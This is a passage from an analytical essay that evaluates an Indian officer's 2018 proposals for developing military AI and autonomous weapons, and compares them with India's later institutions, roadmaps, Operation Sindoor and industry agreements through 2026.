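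Panwar's proposals come from Part II of the 2018 monograph. They follow from his view that a ban on autonomous weapons will not stop India's rivals from building them, so India needs to be able to build them too.

### What Panwar thinks is wrong

Panwar is most critical of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), which runs India's defence laboratories. He complains that it isn't accountable to the people who use its products. DRDO answers to the defence ministry, so the army can protest if it receives a poor radio five years late, but it can't replace the laboratory's director. In the IDSA comment, Panwar wrote that DRDO was unlikely, given its track record, to develop complex autonomous weapons "anytime soon".

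Nobody else was well placed to fill the gap. Indian industry had little incentive to do military research, since a firm that pays for its own prototype has only one obvious customer, which hasn't promised to buy it. Universities could not bid for projects. Commercial companies were leading AI research abroad, but India's large IT industry had produced nothing comparable for defence.

Panwar also blames the armed forces. Officers without specialist training hold technical posts for about three years. If a weapon takes nine years to develop, three officers will run the project in turn, and the one who wrote the requirements will have left well before trials begin. This is perhaps the most convincing part of his diagnosis, because these postings would slow AI projects even if DRDO were excellent.

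Finally, Panwar thought that forces still organised for industrial-age war had made little progress towards network-centric warfare. AI needs those networks to supply it with data such as radar tracks. HQ Integrated Defence Staff, the joint staff of the three services, acknowledged the problem two years later. Its *Primer on Artificial Intelligence for Armed Forces* (2020) listed "very limited network connectivity" among the obstacles to AI and said that existing links might be unreliable.

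### Is the evidence good enough?

In 2018 the defence ministry published a Technology Perspective and Capability Roadmap to tell industry what the forces expected to buy. Panwar's best-known piece of evidence is his finding that none of its 221 entries mentioned AI or robotics.

The planners were less backward than the count implies. ThePrint (2018) reported that the same roadmap included submarine-launched drones and highly manoeuvrable combat drones, which most people would call robots. So the planners wanted some of the machines Panwar had in mind, though the count suggests that they were thinking about vehicles and weapons, and not much about the software that would run them.

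Panwar also compares India with the United States, China and Israel on research spending and on researchers per million people. According to UNESCO figures for the mid-2010s, India spent less than 1% of its national income on research, compared with about 2% in China, almost 3% in the United States and over 4% in Israel. India had roughly 200 researchers per million people, while China had over 1,000, the United States over 4,000 and Israel over 8,000.

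These figures show that India does poorly in research on average, but they are weak evidence about military AI. Because its population is so large, India still had about four times as many researchers as Israel. A few good AI laboratories need hundreds or thousands of capable people, and India certainly had that many. Whether those people wanted to work on defence and whether the system would let them matter more, but national averages don't show either.

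The case against DRDO is also somewhat one-sided. In the Primer, the joint staff agreed that government developers tend to promise too much, but called the services "unrealistically ambitious" in the requirements they set. The services then refuse any system that fails to meet every requirement, even when it has become clear that nobody could meet them all. The staff proposed developing weapons in successive versions, so that the forces could accept a modest first version while work continued on the next.

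### The remedies

Panwar would have the forces begin with doctrine, which is their agreed way of fighting. An army that has decided to hunt tanks with drone swarms knows roughly what range, sensors and radio links it needs. Without that decision, laboratories will follow their own interests and look for military uses only after they have built something.

Bommakanti (2021), in *AI in the Indian Armed Services*, found that India's service and joint doctrines contained a limited view of AI or none at all, but that the services were already using some AI. Practice was therefore ahead of doctrine. That isn't necessarily bad, since people often discover what a new technology is good for by using it. Panwar allows for this by proposing pilot projects of two to five years, whose results could inform the doctrine.

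He also wants project managers to stay for the life of a project. A two-year pilot fits inside a normal three-year posting, but the more ambitious five-year pilots would change managers partway through unless postings were longer. Staying that long would hurt officers' careers in an army that promotes people for commanding troops, so the army would have to find another way to reward a major who spends eight years on one piece of software.

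Panwar proposes innovation centres in universities to bring in outside talent. Inside the forces, he wants lead agencies for AI and for robotics. For AI, he proposes his own Corps of Signals and the college at Mhow that he once commanded. He argues that they have the relevant expertise, since AI is a branch of computing and the college already teaches related subjects.

That is a decent reason for the college to do the teaching, but a weaker one for putting Signals in charge. A tank regiment knows what a tank looks like under a camouflage net, and the artillery knows which errors in a target's position matter. A lead agency run by Signals could easily become another developer that doesn't answer to its users, which is Panwar's complaint about DRDO. As an army corps, Signals would also have trouble leading the navy and air force.

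Panwar's most radical proposal is to place DRDO's laboratories under the services. Practice in other countries offers some support for this. In a later essay in Rajagopalan's volume, Panwar describes American service laboratories as leaders in military AI, along with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and notes that the Chinese military has its own research institutes. The risk is that generals will spend the research budget on immediate problems. DARPA is separate from the American services partly so that it can work on ideas no service has asked for, and India would probably need a similar agency.

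### From "baby steps" to a joint policy

India's official work on military AI started in February 2018, shortly after Panwar's IDSA comment appeared. The defence ministry set up a task force under Natarajan Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the Tata group's holding company. According to CLAWS, an army think tank, the government created two bodies in 2019 on the task force's advice. The Defence AI Council, chaired by the defence minister, sets direction. The Defence AI Project Agency, chaired by the ministry's secretary for defence production, is supposed to speed up projects.

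In the 2022 essay, Panwar described India as "taking baby steps" and said DRDO had made "limited headway" on prototypes such as the Muntra, an unmanned ground vehicle, and the Daksh, a remotely operated one. The funding figures support his view. The task force had recommended setting aside at least 5% of the budget for AI, but the government gave the project agency 1 billion rupees (about $12 million) a year, roughly 0.02% of the 2022 defence budget, though the services could also pay for AI out of their own funds.

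Some of his other evidence was out of date. He again relied on the 2018 roadmap, by then four years old, and he complained of a lack of concept papers without mentioning the joint staff's Primer. In his defence, the Primer is mostly a general introduction to AI with long lists of possible uses, and it contains little about how India would fight.

The omission is odd because the Primer cites Panwar three times. Two citations are to the monograph and one is to his talk at a DRDO seminar in September 2019. Only one of the three supports a reform, which is for the government to give manufacturers incentives to invest more in research. The Primer's conclusion also closely resembles the end of his IDSA comment. Both call for a determined effort with "due impetus" from the "apex level", but Panwar wanted "specialists on board" and the staff wanted "all the stakeholders".

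So people in the joint staff had read Panwar and found him useful. This is much better evidence of a readership than his own references to Future Wars, but it doesn't show that he changed any decision. The staff drew on many sources and differed from him on two important points. It promised a joint doctrine only "once sufficient traction is built", whereas Panwar wanted doctrine first. It also proposed to place service officers in DRDO's projects at every stage, a much smaller change than handing over the laboratories, as Panwar wanted.

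India's joint staff produced something like a doctrine six years later. *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* (Pubby, 2026) reports that the staff's new AI policy formally embraces lethal autonomous weapons, drone swarms and AI-powered cyber operations. The policy requires "meaningful human oversight", which is looser than the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want. A sailor watching a Phalanx gun would probably meet the requirement. The policy goes a long way towards filling the gap Panwar described in 2018, but a list of approved uses falls well short of explaining how to fight with these systems.

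### What Operation Sindoor tested

India and Pakistan fought a short war in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India called its campaign Operation Sindoor. The army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, later described it as an "88-hour trailer", according to a Hindustan Times report in DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025). Eighty-eight hours was too short to develop anything new, so the forces fought with what they already had.

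India's armed forces did better on networks than Panwar's diagnosis would have suggested. Pakistan sent large numbers of drones across the border, and the army met them with Akashteer, a system made by the state-owned company Bharat Electronics that combines data from many radars and passes targets to air-defence units. Lt Gen Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had been in charge of the army's information systems, later said that AI had helped combine sensor data and identify threats. Officials have published too little for outsiders to judge how much of the success was due to AI and how much to ordinary automation, radar and well-trained gunners.

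India also attacked with loitering munitions, which are explosive drones like the Harpy. Pakistan's army identified some of them as Harops, the Harpy's successor. If Pakistan was right, one of the most autonomous weapons India used was imported and, according to Panwar's 2022 essay, contained no AI.

India lost fighter aircraft on the first night, and its chief of defence staff later acknowledged tactical mistakes. Some analysts attribute the losses partly to how Pakistan had linked its Chinese-made fighters and missiles to airborne radar. If they are right, the losses support Panwar's older argument about networks more than his newer one about AI.

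### What India had adopted by late 2026

The ministry published a new capability roadmap in September 2025, and Panwar's word count would give a different result on it. Business Today's *MoD unveils India’s 15-year defence roadmap with AI, nuclear propulsion, hypersonic focus* (2025) listed AI among the roadmap's main themes. The entries include autonomous mine-laying vehicles and tools for detecting deepfakes, according to Vision IAS's *Technology Perspective Capability Roadmap (TPCR) 2025 unveiled by Ministry of Defense* (2025), a summary for civil-service candidates. However, a roadmap only lists what the forces would like to have, and they waited nearly seven years for this update, a very long time in AI.

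The army's own plan for 2026–27 is more modest. RNA Media reported that it covers coordinated drone missions as well as data analysis. But many of the tools listed in PWOnlyIAS's *Indian Army AI Roadmap 2026-27* resemble office software, such as chatbots, speech-to-text programs and language models that summarise intelligence reports. These are sensible places to start, because errors in a summary are easier to catch than errors in firing a weapon, and such small projects suit Panwar's idea of short pilots.

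Private industry has gained the most. In October 2026 the joint staff signed a memorandum of understanding with Sarvam, an Indian company that builds large language models. Sarvam will develop AI for operations, training and decision support in all three services, which will share the same underlying models, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). The ministry's priorities include target acquisition, with humans overseeing operational decisions. The agreement comes close to the direct work between Indian technology companies and the forces that Panwar found missing in 2018. But the memorandum is only a statement of intent, and much will depend on whether orders follow. India's World's *Balancing Global Technology and Self-Reliance*, a commentary on the 2025 roadmap, still called for "tangible incentives" for private firms.

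Universities now have more ways to take part in defence research. The government announced in 2022 that it would open a quarter of the defence research budget to industry, start-ups and universities. DRDO also runs research centres on campuses. The tasks it lists for its centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee include deep-learning hardware and image processing, and it pairs them with its own laboratories. So the innovation centres Panwar wants exist in a sense, but their professors do research for DRDO rather than directly for the armed forces.

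The college at Mhow also has an AI centre of excellence, which Oneindia's *Human-Machine Teaming* names alongside the Defence AI Council as a leader of Indian research in the field. This is roughly the role Panwar wanted for the college. No source connects his proposal with the decision to put the centre there, and the college was an obvious choice because it is the army's main school for computing and communications.

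DRDO remains under the defence ministry, and CLAWS describes DRDO's AI laboratory in Bengaluru as a technical core of the national effort. Naval News's *India Unveils 15-Year Technology and Capability Roadmap for Navy* (2025) reported that the services' new roadmap of requirements incorporates DRDO's comments. Panwar wanted the services, as users, to direct DRDO, but in this case DRDO advised them on what to ask for, which may at least make the requirements more realistic.

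Staffing has probably changed least. The Primer suggested study leave, hiring civilian experts and perhaps a separate AI cadre. These measures would put more trained people into technical posts, but the army could still move them to other posts after three years.
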